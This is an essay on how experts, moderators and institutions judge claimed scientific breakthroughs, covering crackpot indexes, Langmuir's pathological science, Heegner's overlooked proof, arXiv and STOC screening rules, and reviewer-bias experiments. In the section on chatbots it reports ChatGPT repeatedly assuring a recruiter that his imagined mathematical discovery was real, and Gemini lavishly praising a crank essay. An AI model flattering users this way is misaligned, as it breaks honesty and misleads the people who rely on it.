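Nearly all mathematicians use the typesetting system TeX. Aaronson estimated, half-seriously, that checking for its absence catches at least 60 percent of wrong breakthrough claims. He knew of few exceptions, among them David Deutsch and Lov Grover, who both wrote breakthrough papers without it. If 5 percent of correct breakthrough papers also lack TeX, its absence is 12 times as common among wrong papers as among correct ones, a likelihood ratio of 5/60, or 1/12. Using TeX is much weaker evidence in a paper's favor, because 95 percent of correct papers and 40 percent of wrong ones would use it, a ratio of about 2.4.

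The astronomer Michael J. I. Brown explains why sloppy presentation should be a useful warning sign. Careful science takes months or years, so someone who has done it has time to proofread the manuscript and draw clear figures. When two researchers claimed to have detected probable signals from extraterrestrials, their blurry graphs made him suspicious. He kept reading and found that the result relied on a mathematical method notorious for producing spurious patterns, which was a better reason for doubt.

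Baez's crackpot index gives some of its highest scores for conduct. Authors get 40 points for comparing themselves to Galileo and another 40 for alleging that the scientific establishment is conspiring against them. But a correct author whom everyone has rejected may become bitter too. The index also gives 20 points for bringing up past ridicule, which Shechtman could have done truthfully. Sticking to a false statement after careful correction adds only five points, although it should be more telling, since people who ignore corrections keep their mistakes. Good conduct doesn't make a claim right, either. Aaronson praised Friedland for withdrawing his claim once the flaw came to light.

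People who can't check the work usually fall back on credentials. In Scientific American's *In Physics, Telling Cranks from Experts Ain't Easy*, a journalist admits that he could not find the flaws in a crank's letter any more than he could check the mathematics of quantum electrodynamics, so he trusted experts at places like Caltech. He also recalls that the astronomer Fred Hoyle, who helped work out how stars build heavy elements, told him that flu viruses came from outer space. A credential is better evidence within the field where someone earned it, but even there it is evidence only of training in the existing framework.

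### Content that gives a proof away

The strongest signs come from what else an argument would prove if it worked. 3SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions, each offering three alternatives, can all hold at once. Many people have tried to prove that no computer can solve it quickly. If their reasoning would also apply to 2SAT, the version with two alternatives, a judge can know it contains a mistake without finding it, because a fast method for 2SAT exists. One commenter on Aaronson's post remembered raising this problem with an author, who replied that his lemma was false for 2SAT precisely because a fast method exists.

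Friedland's paper had a related problem. Another researcher argued that his approach, if sound, would also have proved that P equals NP. In 2010 Vinay Deolalikar claimed to have proved that P does not equal NP. According to *Eight Signs A Claimed P≠NP Proof Is Wrong* (2010), he analyzed the structure of a problem's solutions, which could not separate the hard problems from much easier ones. Specialists established this within days, but they had to study the paper to do so.

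Contradicting a known impossibility result is just as damaging. Aaronson once spent four months proving a limit on how fast quantum computers can solve a certain problem, and later used the result to reject papers without reading them. This test works well in mathematics, where a theorem stays proved. In the empirical sciences, the accepted result may be a theory that the new work would replace. Continental drift contradicted the American model of the floating crust, which turned out to be wrong.

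Aaronson's tenth sign is that the techniques seem too weak for the problem. He calls it the slipperiest sign but often the decisive one, and compares it to a friend who blindfolds you in Boston, drives for twenty minutes and says you're in Beijing. A commenter objected that a celebrated 2002 proof, which gave a fast method for recognizing prime numbers, failed this test and two others. Aaronson disagreed, because he had seen a big new idea in the paper and a reason why nobody had tried it before. Both knew the proof was correct but still disagreed about whether it showed the signs. Someone who doesn't know the field has little hope of applying this sign reliably.

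### Langmuir's symptoms and their critics

Langmuir based his list on experiments that had fooled honest scientists. In 1929 Bergen Davis of Columbia University reported that fast-moving alpha particles captured electrons only at certain voltages, which had to be right to a hundredth of a volt. His colleague Barnes measured the effect by counting faint flashes on a screen in a dark room. Langmuir visited the laboratory and had the assistant change the voltage without telling Barnes. When Barnes could not guess the setting, his counts bore no relation to it.

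Langmuir listed six symptoms. A barely detectable cause produces the effect, and a stronger cause does not make it larger. The effect stays close to the limit of detection. Its supporters claim great accuracy, propose fantastic theories and answer criticism with improvised excuses. Support rises to about half of those involved and then fades.

Christopher Cooper, in a letter printed in *Second Opinions on 'Pathological Science'* (1990), objects that most of these symptoms are ordinary features of good science. Many sound experiments combine large numbers of weak measurements, and scientists with conventional theories also improvise answers to their critics. Revolutionary experiments often come with a flawed explanation, as Wegener's evidence did. The last symptom, fading support, can be recognized only after it has happened. Cooper thinks only the first has real diagnostic value, and even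 that one would count against the discovery of superconductivity. Critics could have applied the label "pathological" to every controversial experiment he could think of.

Langmuir's own use of the list supports the objection. He applied it to J. B. Rhine's card-guessing experiments on extrasensory perception. In the same set of letters, K. Ramakrishna Rao, who directed the institution Rhine had founded, quotes a 1938 newspaper report in which Langmuir said that he could not yet find anything wrong with the experiments but that they had every indication of being wrong. Langmuir also accused Rhine of leaving out a low-scoring series, but Rao says it appears in a 1940 book by Rhine and his associates. Rao had an interest in defending Rhine, and few scientists accept extrasensory perception. Still, a judge who relies on symptoms can reach a reasonable verdict and get the facts wrong.

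Some wrong work also passes a test that should have exposed it. Fred Allison claimed he could identify minute amounts of chemicals from tiny delays in a beam of light. According to Langmuir, colleagues gave Allison twenty or thirty secretly labeled solutions, and he identified them all. Wendell Latimer, a respected chemist, used the method to report a new form of hydrogen but could never repeat the result afterward. Langmuir had no explanation for either success.

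### Several signs with one cause

Cooper grants that Langmuir's symptoms should raise serious doubts when they appear together. How serious those doubts should be depends on whether the symptoms are independent. The first two both tend to occur when someone measures at the edge of what the eye can see, so finding the second after the first adds little reason for doubt.

Suppose a paper ignores earlier work, thanks no colleagues and spends pages defining textbook terms, and that each of these signs appears in 60 percent of wrong papers and 20 percent of right ones, a likelihood ratio of 1/3. A claim with a 1 percent chance of being right has odds of 1 to 99. If the signs are independent, they multiply the odds by 1/27, giving 1 to 2,673, or about 0.04 percent. But perhaps all three come from working alone and always appear together. Then the second and third add no evidence, and the odds are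 1 to 297, or about 0.34 percent. A judge who multiplied all three ratios would set the odds nine times too low.

Point scores have the same weakness. Adding points makes sense when the signs are independent, because the logarithms of their likelihood ratios also add. But on Baez's index, an author who mentions Galileo, alleges a conspiracy and calls one critic a "hidebound reactionary" gets 100 points, even though all three signs may come from a single grievance.

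### Goldman's novice and the rival experts

Laypeople often have to choose between two people who both claim expertise. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks whether they can do this rationally without becoming experts themselves. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

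Novices usually can't assess the arguments because they don't know whether the technical premises are true. But they may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman treats this as an indirect sign that the first expert knows more, though he warns that quick, smooth answers may reflect only practice at debating. Biases can be easier to see. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies.

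Goldman's treatment of agreement uses the same reasoning as the calculation about signs. Suppose expert X believes a claim and expert Y agrees. The likelihood ratio for both opinions together is:

(ratio for X's belief) × (chance that Y agrees with X if the claim is true ÷ chance that Y agrees with X if it is false)

If Y would agree with X equally often whether X is right or wrong, Y's agreement adds no evidence. A thousand devoted followers of a guru therefore add nothing to the guru's own opinion. In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that this principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. Goldman's algebra is right for the case he defines, but real followers often choose whom to follow. If they choose partly by past success, having many followers is some evidence that the leader is reliable.

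All five kinds of evidence can fail at once when the whole expert community lacks the framework. A novice in 1928 who applied them to continental drift would have sided with Wegener's American opponents, who had the stronger argument about forces, more supporters, better geological credentials and a better record of successful predictions. There was no obvious difference in financial interest between the two sides.

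Goldman says that experts certify trainees who have mastered the methods and facts the experts consider fundamental, so a credential indicates agreement with the people who awarded it. He adds that a bias shared by an entire field is especially hard for a novice to detect. He suggests that track records may be a novice's best evidence, but success on questions the old framework handled well may not carry over to a question it handles badly.

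### Kurt Heegner's discounted proof

Ordinary whole numbers split into primes in only one way, but larger number systems can lack this property. If we include the square root of −5, for example, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5), and none of these factors splits further. A system's class number measures how far it departs from unique factorization, and equals one when factorization is unique. Carl Friedrich Gauss found nine systems with class number one that come from the square root of a negative number, and conjectured that there were no others.

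Kurt Heegner published a proof in 1952. According to Patterson's *The life of Kurt Heegner*, he was a private scholar who worked on electronic engineering as well as mathematics and never held a university appointment. Mathematicians did not accept the proof. Booher's *Modular Curves and the Class Number One Problem* attributes this to gaps in Heegner's paper and in the work by Heinrich Weber it relied on. Weber's book dated from the 1890s, and its subject had since gone out of fashion. The mathematician Bryan Birch later wrote that by 1952 nobody was left who knew the book well enough to appreciate Heegner's achievement.

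Heegner died in 1965. The following year Harold Stark and Alan Baker solved the problem, and mathematicians then reread Heegner's paper and found it sound. In 1969 Stark published a paper about the supposed gap. The theorem now carries Heegner's name, usually alongside Stark's, and Birch developed Heegner's ideas into a tool that number theorists still use.

Heegner showed several warning signs. He was an outsider who claimed to have solved a famous problem about 150 years old, and his written proof had gaps. It isn't clear how much his lack of a university post mattered, because the recorded objection was mathematical. He also passed some of the tests, since he built on earlier work and published in a respected journal. His critics made a mistake similar to that of Wegener's critics when they treated the gaps in the proof as a reason to think the method did not work. Filling the gaps required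 learning Weber's mathematics, which hardly anyone had a reason to do until the answer was known by other means.

### What chatbots did to the signs of style

Brown's argument about sloppy manuscripts depends on polish taking effort. A chatbot can now turn rough notes into fluent prose and TeX in minutes, whether or not the ideas are any good. If the share of wrong papers without TeX falls from 60 percent to 5 percent, the same as for right papers, both likelihood ratios become 1. The lack of TeX is then no longer evidence that a paper is wrong, and using TeX no longer raises the odds that it is right by a factor of 2.4.

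Chatbots can also persuade the author. In August 2025 *The New York Times* reported on Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter living near Toronto. Over about three weeks of conversation, ChatGPT convinced him that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break widely used encryption. He tried to warn security agencies and experts but got little response. Brooks did seek correction, but he repeatedly asked ChatGPT itself whether the discovery was real, and it reassured him. He gave up the belief after Google's Gemini told him it was very unlikely to be true.

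*Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous writer eggsyntax, recommends the newspaper's article to people in a similar position. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The post's warning signs include a long conversation in which the chatbot confirms the breakthrough, praise for the user's brilliance, no earlier peer-reviewed work in the field, and words such as "recursive", "fractal" and "quantum".

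The post then gives the user three steps. First, the user should show the work to a different chatbot that has no memory of them, without saying whose work it is, and decide beforehand how much weight to give the answer. Second, they should state a specific hypothesis, publish its predictions in advance, and run an experiment that could refute it. Third, they should write the shortest and clearest account possible and politely ask for feedback. According to an addendum, a chatbot's involvement is no reason to dismiss an idea.

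In the comments, Charlie Steiner called the second step the weakest part, because scientists also do observational studies, build instruments and find simpler explanations of existing data. He would ask whether the author knows the state of the art and has worked hard to make the idea useful to other scientists. Eggsyntax mostly agreed but worried that people who had been fooled would assume any exception applied to them. That is a fair defense of the step as advice to authors, but judges who used it as a filter would reject some good theoretical work.

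Another commenter tried the first step on a "crank-flavored" essay about aging. Gemini praised it lavishly, while Claude gave it 7 out of 10 for validity and 2 out of 10 for novelty. Nobody had established how good the essay was, so this is weak evidence about how well the step works, but it shows that the verdict can depend on which chatbot is used. A third commenter worried that chatbots would overrate ideas that sound clever and underrate those that sound stupid, as some breakthroughs do at first. Someone else recognized their own project in the list of signs and felt crushed. They kept working on it, but warned that the post could discourage people with sensible ideas.

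### Invented references

Chatbots sometimes cite works that don't exist, so a nonexistent reference is now also a warning sign. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers and a database of journal articles. They searched for each cited title in several scholarly databases. Some titles failed to match even before chatbots became common, often because of formatting errors or obscure sources, so the researchers counted only the excess over that earlier rate. They estimated 146,932 invented citations for 2025, assuming that the trend measured up to August continued through December.

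A judge who lacks the framework can still check whether a paper's references exist, and the preprint server arXiv now penalizes authors for invented ones. In August 2025, 2.2 percent of the references in manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected were invented, 4.5 times the rate in accepted manuscripts. Moderators don't decide whether a paper's claims are true, so this ratio is not quite a likelihood ratio for wrong versus right work. Accepted manuscripts also far outnumber rejected ones, so they contained an estimated 78.8 percent of the invented references.

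Most of the increase in invented references came from papers in which fewer than a tenth of the references failed to match, so the invented references were not concentrated in a few worthless papers. An author can do sound research and still paste in a bad reference without checking it. An invented reference is therefore stronger evidence of carelessness than of false conclusions. Looking for invented references also misses a harder problem that Zhao and colleagues describe, in which a real source does not support the claim attached to it. This warning sign may become less useful, since authors could use reference-checking software to remove invented references before anyone else sees the paper.

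### Which signs still discriminate

Chatbots have the least effect on signs that test a paper's content against something already known. If an argument implies that 2SAT is hard, when 2SAT is known to be easy, better prose cannot fix it. A judge can use these signs knowing only the older framework, so they suit a specialist facing an unfamiliar theory. They are strongest when the paper contradicts a proved theorem or a reliable observation, and weaker when it contradicts a theory. A gap in the argument is weaker evidence than a contradiction because someone may be able to fill it, as Heegner's case shows.

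A judge can still learn something from what an author changes after a specific criticism. A fast, fluent reply used to suggest some command of the subject, but a chatbot can now write one. Withdrawing a false step, or repairing it in a way the critic accepts, is harder to fake. To use this test, the judge first has to find a specific mistake, and that usually takes an expert.

A layperson has less to go on. The largest penalty on Baez's index, 50 points, is for claiming a revolutionary theory without giving any concrete testable predictions, and in physics a layperson can often see whether a paper contains any. If it doesn't, that is a good reason to put the paper aside. A chatbot can write a prediction as easily as a bibliography, so finding one counts for much less until someone tests it.

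## How preprint servers and conferences screen submissions

Institutions that receive thousands of papers a month can't have a specialist read each one closely, so they turn warning signs into rules. The largest preprint server, arXiv, does this for papers that authors want to share before peer review. The physicist Paul Ginsparg started it in 1991 for a small group of colleagues to share drafts. According to Jones (2026), it now holds nearly 3 million papers, mainly in physics, mathematics and computer science.

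### A paper's path through arXiv

A first-time author needs an endorsement from an established arXiv author in the same field. An endorsement covers only particular subject categories, so a physicist may need a new one to post in mathematics. Some authors qualify automatically. In mathematics, according to *Math Endorsement*, this requires both an email address at a research institution and an earlier paper that a co-author submitted.

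Software then checks the file. In *Preprint Déjà Vu*, Ginsparg (2017) mentions checks for missing text or references, mismatched author names, and any overlap of seven or more words with other papers.

Two further programs analyze the language. Reyes-Galindo (2016), in *Automating the Horae*, describes them after interviewing Ginsparg, five moderators and several people who had trouble posting. The first is a subject classifier, which looks at technical words such as "superconductivity" or "black hole". It is a "naive Bayes" classifier. For each category, a program of this type calculates a score:

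score = category's share of all papers × frequency of word 1 in that category × frequency of word 2 in that category × …

The category with the highest score is the best match. The method is called naive because it treats the words as independent evidence, which they aren't, but it still sorts papers well. Ginsparg built the classifier only for sorting, and he was surprised to find that the papers it couldn't place in any category were often fringe work.

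The second program, which Ginsparg called "The Holy Grail of Crackpot Filtering", ignores the technical words and counts the most common ones, such as "the" and "of". In most long texts, the second most common word appears about half as often as the first, the third about a third as often, and so on (Zipf's law). Small departures from this pattern depend on the subject and the writer's native language. Ginsparg reduced the word counts to two dimensions, chosen to show the largest differences between papers, and plotted the results. Physics and computer science papers formed separate clusters, and papers by people without the usual training tended to fall outside them.

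Volunteer specialist moderators then look at the submissions, usually only the title and abstract. They decide whether a paper is in the right category and whether a competent journal editor would at least send it to referees. The moderators whom Reyes-Galindo interviewed relied on familiar names, standard topics, the methods used and suitable references. All said they accepted a paper when in doubt. One estimated rejecting three to five papers in ten years. If nobody flags a paper, it appears automatically.

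A moderator with doubts can leave the paper where it is, move it to another specialist category, reject it, or send it to "general physics" or "general mathematics". These two categories are for papers that come from legitimate submitters but that moderators think no specialist community will want. Ginsparg modeled general physics on the American Physical Society conference sessions where any member can speak. Nothing on the site marked general physics as inferior, but Reyes-Galindo collected comments from physicists who called it a trash bin and a home for laymen's fantasies.

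Authors can appeal arXiv's decisions to a separate group of moderators. In some cases arXiv won't consider an appeal until a journal has accepted the paper. The decision on appeal is final and comes without feedback.

### Interest as a stand-in for quality

Moderators don't check whether a proof works or whether the data support the conclusion, so arXiv has no rate of false acceptance in the usual sense. Ginsparg concedes that this minimal quality control is not remotely sufficient by itself, but such light screening lets good work reach experts quickly. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes, only on arXiv and was awarded a Fields Medal for it.

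Reyes-Galindo objects that arXiv treats interest to an existing community as a proxy for quality. This is a serious problem for work that uses a new framework. Both language programs measure how closely a paper resembles what specialists already write, so they may rate a correct paper full of unfamiliar concepts as unusual as crank work. Moderators see the subject classifier's results before they decide, and arXiv updates the software partly based on their decisions. The two checks can therefore make the same mistakes, although the moderators doubted that the software influenced them much and Reyes-Galindo did not test whether it did.

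arXiv moderators rejected slightly under 1 percent of physics submissions between July 2014 and June 2015, so at most that share was rejected wrongly. The rate for heterodox work could still be far higher. If 10 of 10,000 papers were heterodox and right, a filter that rejected 1 percent would turn away 100 papers, and all 10 could be among them. The figure also leaves out papers that moderators moved to the general categories and authors who never got an endorsement. CERN Courier (2026) reports that rejection rates have since climbed and that the number of papers held for review has climbed even faster.

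Some authors have complained that the filter misjudged them. Baez (2022) describes the astrophysicist Philip Helbig, who wrote a review of a problem in cosmology. Moderators tried to put it in general physics, and arXiv still refused to list it under astrophysics after *Monthly Notices of the Royal Astronomical Society*, a leading journal, published it. For years, a theorist whom Reyes-Galindo calls Sisyphus posted papers using unusual mathematics to a prestigious category. Then moderators began refusing them. When conference proceedings published one of these papers, arXiv agreed to post it, but only in general physics. In 2016 the physicist Nicolas Gisin accused moderators of blacklisting two of his students. According to Physics Today (2016), he thought they had refused the students' second paper because the first was controversial, though arXiv gave him no reason.

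*Non-standard Models and the Sociology of Cosmology* (2013) makes the broader complaint that moderators send papers denying the expansion of the universe to general physics, where hardly anyone reads them. Most of those papers are probably wrong, and a journal's acceptance doesn't prove that a paper, including Helbig's, is right. But his case shows that a quick look by moderators can be harder to pass than review by a good journal. None of these accounts describes a rejected claim that turned out to be a breakthrough.

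### What viXra shows about false rejection

In 2009 the independent physicist Philip Gibbs founded viXra ("arXiv" spelled backwards), which let people post any kind of paper. He told Physics World (2009) that it was partly an experiment to find out what wasn't getting into arXiv. In principle, viXra could provide a record of the outsiders who failed, which stories of vindicated outsiders lack.

Kelk and Devine (2012) compared 20 physics papers from each server. They matched the papers by subject and, to avoid biasing the selection, chose the months at random and took the tenth paper from each.

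| Feature | arXiv | viXra |
|---|---|---|
| Only one author | 35% | 90% |
| University or similar affiliation | 100% | 35% |
| Published in a journal or equivalent | 65% | 15% |
| Cited at least once | 35% | 10% |
| References per paper | 26 | 11.5 |
| Numbered equations per paper | 24 | 28 |

The viXra papers had slightly more equations, so a layperson could not have identified them by a lack of mathematics. The other differences are larger, but in a sample of 20, each paper accounts for five percentage points. The true share of viXra papers with a university affiliation could be from about 15 to 59 percent.

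Kelk and Devine compared who posts on each server and did not check whether any of the papers were correct. arXiv's own rules contributed to the differences they found, because an institutional address made it easier to post there. Affiliation is therefore a good clue to which server a paper came from, but the comparison doesn't measure how well affiliation distinguishes correct papers from incorrect ones.

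Three of the 20 viXra papers had appeared in a journal or equivalent. Nobody recorded whether arXiv had refused those three, and authors have also posted papers on viXra that were already on arXiv, so the three are only weak evidence that arXiv missed sound work. The sample also leaves out anyone whom arXiv wrongly turned away and who went to a journal or gave up instead of posting on viXra, as some presumably did.

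The sample is also too small to find rare successes. If experts had checked all 20 papers and found every one wrong, up to 14 percent of the archive could still have been right, at the usual 95 percent level of confidence. To rule out a rate of one in a thousand, they would have had to check about 3,000 papers without finding a correct one, which is nearly all of the 3,140 that the archive held in July 2012. Nobody is likely to do this, since Reyes-Galindo reports that professional physicists regard viXra as containing nothing of interest, so a correct breakthrough could go unread there.

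Gibbs himself told Reyes-Galindo that arXiv serves its purpose well most of the time. Someone has since built viXra One, an index of viXra papers that meet arXiv's basic requirements. Readers of an unfiltered server still want a filter, but inclusion in this index doesn't show that a paper is correct either.

### Four new rules in twelve months

The first of arXiv's recent changes, in October 2025, required survey articles and position papers (which argue for a view) to pass peer review before being submitted. It applied only to computer science. HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications* notes that moderators had previously accepted such papers at their discretion. Gault (2026) reports that arXiv made the change because of a flood of low-effort articles written by language models.

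On January 21, 2026, arXiv tightened its endorsement rules. Until then, first-time authors could qualify with just an email address at a reputable institution. The astronomer Ralph Wijers, who chaired arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Jones that the aim was to curb the growing number of fraudulent submissions.

In May 2026, arXiv announced one-year bans for authors who submit unchecked AI output. A ban requires incontrovertible evidence, such as invented references or a chatbot's leftover instruction to replace sample data with real numbers. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist who helps run arXiv, argued that if authors haven't checked such things, "we can't trust anything in the paper". techyes reports that a moderator must document the problem, a section chair must confirm it, and authors can appeal.

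The announcement also said that banned authors would need peer review before posting again. By July, arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, had described a milder rule to CERN Courier, under which arXiv would require peer-reviewed work only in some cases and typically lift that requirement after three peer-reviewed papers.

In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026), the research-integrity specialist Reese Richardson doubted that arXiv had the staff to handle thousands of cases and appeals. If arXiv punished only a few, he said, the ban would not deter many people. The blogger luispedro objected that banning all of a paper's authors punishes people for things they could not control. In large life-science projects, some co-authors can't judge every part of the paper even in principle.

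On October 1, 2026, arXiv began limiting each person to two new papers per calendar month and three under consideration at once. Boboris (2026) explains in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that AI has removed the practical limit on how fast anyone could produce independent papers. arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. That last group generated almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five submissions.

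Submissions rose again after the cap took effect. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 in October, about 4 percent more than in September. A single month can't show what would have happened without the cap, but a large fall was unlikely because the cap restrains only the heaviest users. Ginsparg counted more than 250,000 active submitters in 2017, and at two papers each they could send arXiv 500,000 papers a month.

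Even those users may avoid the limit, because a paper counts only against the allowance of the person who submits it. The blogger telescoper (2026) therefore expects members of large collaborations to take turns submitting.

### The STOC 2027 rules

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Its program committee writes in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. For the 2027 conference, authors can submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a video of an author explaining the work. Both authors and reviewers may use AI.

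The video tests whether an author understands the paper, not whether the paper is correct. An author who can say why earlier attempts failed, and which step gets past the obstacle, probably understands the proof. Someone who pasted in a proof from a chatbot may struggle to explain this. But a chatbot can also write the video's script, and viewers can't ask follow-up questions, so a short live interview would be harder to fake.

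The rule could also keep out a correct proof that nobody can yet explain. Rejecting such a proof makes sense if a conference exists to spread understanding, but would be a false rejection if the aim were to collect true theorems.

Making submissions public makes mistakes more embarrassing. Ginsparg says this pressure works on arXiv, where errors stay visible permanently and some authors claim to "sweat bullets" before posting. The disadvantage is that reviewers can see who wrote each paper. STOC used double-blind reviewing in 2026 so that an unknown author's name could not count against the paper.

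Submissions also rose under these rules. In November 2026 the conference's public list, *STOC 2027 Submissions*, showed 1,665 papers, up from about 800 for each of the two previous editions. There might have been even more without the rules.

ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, limits how many papers an author can submit based on their publication record. For 2027, authors who have published at a major conference in AI or a related field can submit up to 20 papers, while everyone else can submit only one.

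### Moderators' time, connections and merit

Avasthi (2026), a supporter of open science who drafted her post with the AI model Claude, objects that arXiv's cap of two submissions a month per author ties the pace of publication to how much its volunteers can read. She argues that if a small group of authors causes the trouble, arXiv should restrict that group. Instead, the cap restricts a laboratory with three finished papers or a student posting thesis chapters, while a paper mill (a business that sells fake papers) can get around it by rotating submitters. Rejected papers count toward the limit, so an author whose paper is wrongly rejected also loses one of that month's two submissions. She expects authors to hold back work they fear a moderator might not like.

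arXiv's reply is that its moderators' time was already being rationed, and badly. In a statement about the cap, Dietterich said that a relatively small share of authors send in many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of that time, which can delay other people's papers by days or weeks. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools.

Hahnel (2026), in *What's so wrong with everyone and anyone publishing "research"?*, compares two hypothetical collections: 1,000 papers of which 100 are useful, and 100,000 papers of which 1,000 are useful. The second contains ten times as much useful work. But if specialists have time to read only 1,000 papers and choose them at random, they find about 100 useful ones in the first collection and 10 in the second. More submissions can therefore lead people to notice fewer discoveries, unless quick screening improves.

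Avasthi wants that improvement. She suggests that software check whether the statistics can be recomputed from the data, and that papers with a complete record of data, code and earlier versions move faster. This would help with experiments, but a theorist with a new idea may have little more than the argument to show. Sigurðsson says the tools also go out of date quickly, because AI improves and users adapt to whatever arXiv does. Avasthi is right that the cap is poorly aimed, but her alternative wasn't ready in October.

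Critics say endorsement rewards connections. In *Open Letter* (2026), an independent researcher says they disclosed a disability to arXiv, asked for accommodation, and were told that "we cannot make exceptions". viXra One argues that endorsement can make submitting prohibitively hard for people outside the profession. Ginsparg openly described the community to Reyes-Galindo as "our friends and the friends of our friends".

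arXiv defends endorsement as a much cheaper way than peer review to keep its content relevant, and points out that people without one can still use their own websites or submit to journals. That is true, but a personal website is a poor substitute. Reyes-Galindo found that in some fields, exclusion from arXiv amounts to exclusion from the main channel through which researchers read one another's work.

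### Which outsiders each rule stops

| Rule | Who is most likely to be stopped | Who can usually get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Peer review first for computer science surveys and position papers | Someone with an unusual overview or argument that no journal or conference wants | Anyone reporting an ordinary research result |
| Endorsement | A newcomer who knows nobody in the field | A student whose supervisor already posts there |
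| One-year ban | A careless chatbot user, and possibly the co-authors | Someone who removes the obvious traces |
| Two submissions a month | A prolific author working alone | A group that takes turns, or anyone with a single paper |
| STOC's video | An author who can't explain the proof | An author with a good script |
| ICLR's limit for newcomers | A newcomer with several papers | A newcomer with one paper |

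The submission caps are unlikely to block an outsider with one great discovery. Kurt Heegner, the private scholar whose correct proof mathematicians discounted for years, could have submitted it under any of these caps and presumably explained it on video. Endorsement would have been harder, since he had no university post and would have needed a number theorist to vouch for him.

The same endorsement requirement would probably have stopped Allan Brooks, the recruiter whom ChatGPT convinced that he had found a new kind of mathematics. An endorser who read Heegner's paper carefully might have seen that it deserved attention, but only if they knew the old mathematics behind it, which hardly anyone did.

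## How expert reviewers treat unconventional work

An arXiv moderator usually sees only a title and an abstract. Referees for journals and funding panels read the whole submission and are supposed to know the field, so they have a better chance of recognizing when a claim that contradicts accepted views is correct. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, thought referees should reject most claims that contradict accepted views, usually without finding out what was wrong with them. He held this view even though other chemists had rejected his own theory for decades.

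### Polanyi's defense of orthodoxy

Polanyi's theory concerned adsorption, in which gas molecules collect on the surface of a solid. In 1914 he proposed that the solid attracts gas from a short distance away, so the gas can build up in a layer many molecules thick. Nobody then knew of a force that could do this. Most chemists came to prefer a theory by Irving Langmuir, who later listed the symptoms of pathological science. In his theory, bonds at the surface hold a layer only one molecule thick. Physicists described a suitable force around 1930, but Polanyi's theory stayed out of favor long afterward. Chemists now use both theories, for different kinds of surface.

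Polanyi told this story in *Science* in 1963 and did not conclude that his critics had behaved badly. In a passage reprinted in Nathan Jones's *Orthodoxy and Dissent*, Polanyi argued that science needs an orthodoxy that "can permit only a limited degree of dissent". Scientists receive far more implausible claims than they can test, so they have to presume that evidence against the accepted view is mistaken. Polanyi admitted that the authority of current opinion is also "an unceasing menace to scientific progress". He mainly wanted scientists to be honest about relying on that authority, and criticized Bertrand Russell for writing that science had triumphed by replacing authority with observation.

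Polanyi's reasoning fits the fact that nearly all heterodox claims are wrong, which makes even a crude filter worth having. But it doesn't establish how strict the filter should be. That depends on how many correct claims reviewers reject, which can't be estimated from one man's experience. Polanyi was also unusual among rejected authors because he had a successful career in other branches of chemistry to fall back on.

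### Two experiments on reviewers

In 2000 Karl Resch, Edzard Ernst and John Garrow published an experiment on whether reviewers are biased against unconventional medicine. According to the journalist Geoff Watts, they wrote a short report of a clinical trial that had never taken place, in two versions that differed only in the treatment tested. One version tested hydroxycitrate, an orthodox appetite suppressant, and the other tested homeopathic sulfur. Garrow edited a nutrition journal and used its letterhead to send each reviewer one of the versions. The supposed authors worked at a nonexistent institute in Vienna. One reviewer became suspicious when he learned that colleagues had received slightly different copies of the same paper, but nobody else noticed.

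Reviewers rated the homeopathic trial as significantly less important, but the two versions did not differ significantly on eight more specific ratings, including methodology and reliability. Watts suggests that the reviewers found nothing wrong with the homeopathic paper and simply disliked it. Garrow was surprised that the difference was so small. He thought an orthodox journal would probably accept a well-run trial of an unconventional treatment, and that few such trials appear because few people do them.

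Green, in *Biased Reviewers?*, raised the serious objection that the researchers had ignored whether there was any scientific reason to expect the unconventional treatment to work. Suppose well-run trials show a benefit 80 percent of the time when a treatment works and 5 percent of the time when it doesn't, a likelihood ratio of 16. If one in four orthodox drugs of this kind works, a reported benefit makes it 84 percent likely that the drug works. If one in a thousand homeopathic remedies works, the same result leaves the chance below 2 percent. So the experiment shows that reviewers treat the same evidence differently when the claim is unconventional, but not that they are wrong to do so.

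*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports a larger experiment, run inside a real grant competition at an American medical school. Researchers submitted 150 short proposals on diseases of the hormone system. The experimenters recruited 142 accomplished medical scientists, only some of whom worked on these diseases. Each scientist scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact, without knowing who had written them or who else was scoring them.

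A librarian labeled each proposal with standard keywords from the medical literature. Boudreau and colleagues compared these keywords with those on each evaluator's own papers to measure how close the evaluator was to the subject. They measured a proposal's novelty by the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in an earlier paper.

Evaluators whose expertise was closest to a proposal scored it about 0.9 points lower than the most distant evaluators did, probably because they could see more flaws. The most novel proposals scored an estimated 2.7 points or so lower than the least novel. A little novelty raised scores, and the penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth. According to Innovation Growth Lab, an earlier version of the study put the penalty at 4.5 percentile ranks for each standard deviation of novelty, which is noticeable but not severe.

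Scores for highly novel proposals varied no more than scores for other proposals. Most reviewers seem to penalize high novelty, so adding more reviewers would not remove the penalty. Evaluators close to the subject also showed no sign of treating novelty differently from those further from it.

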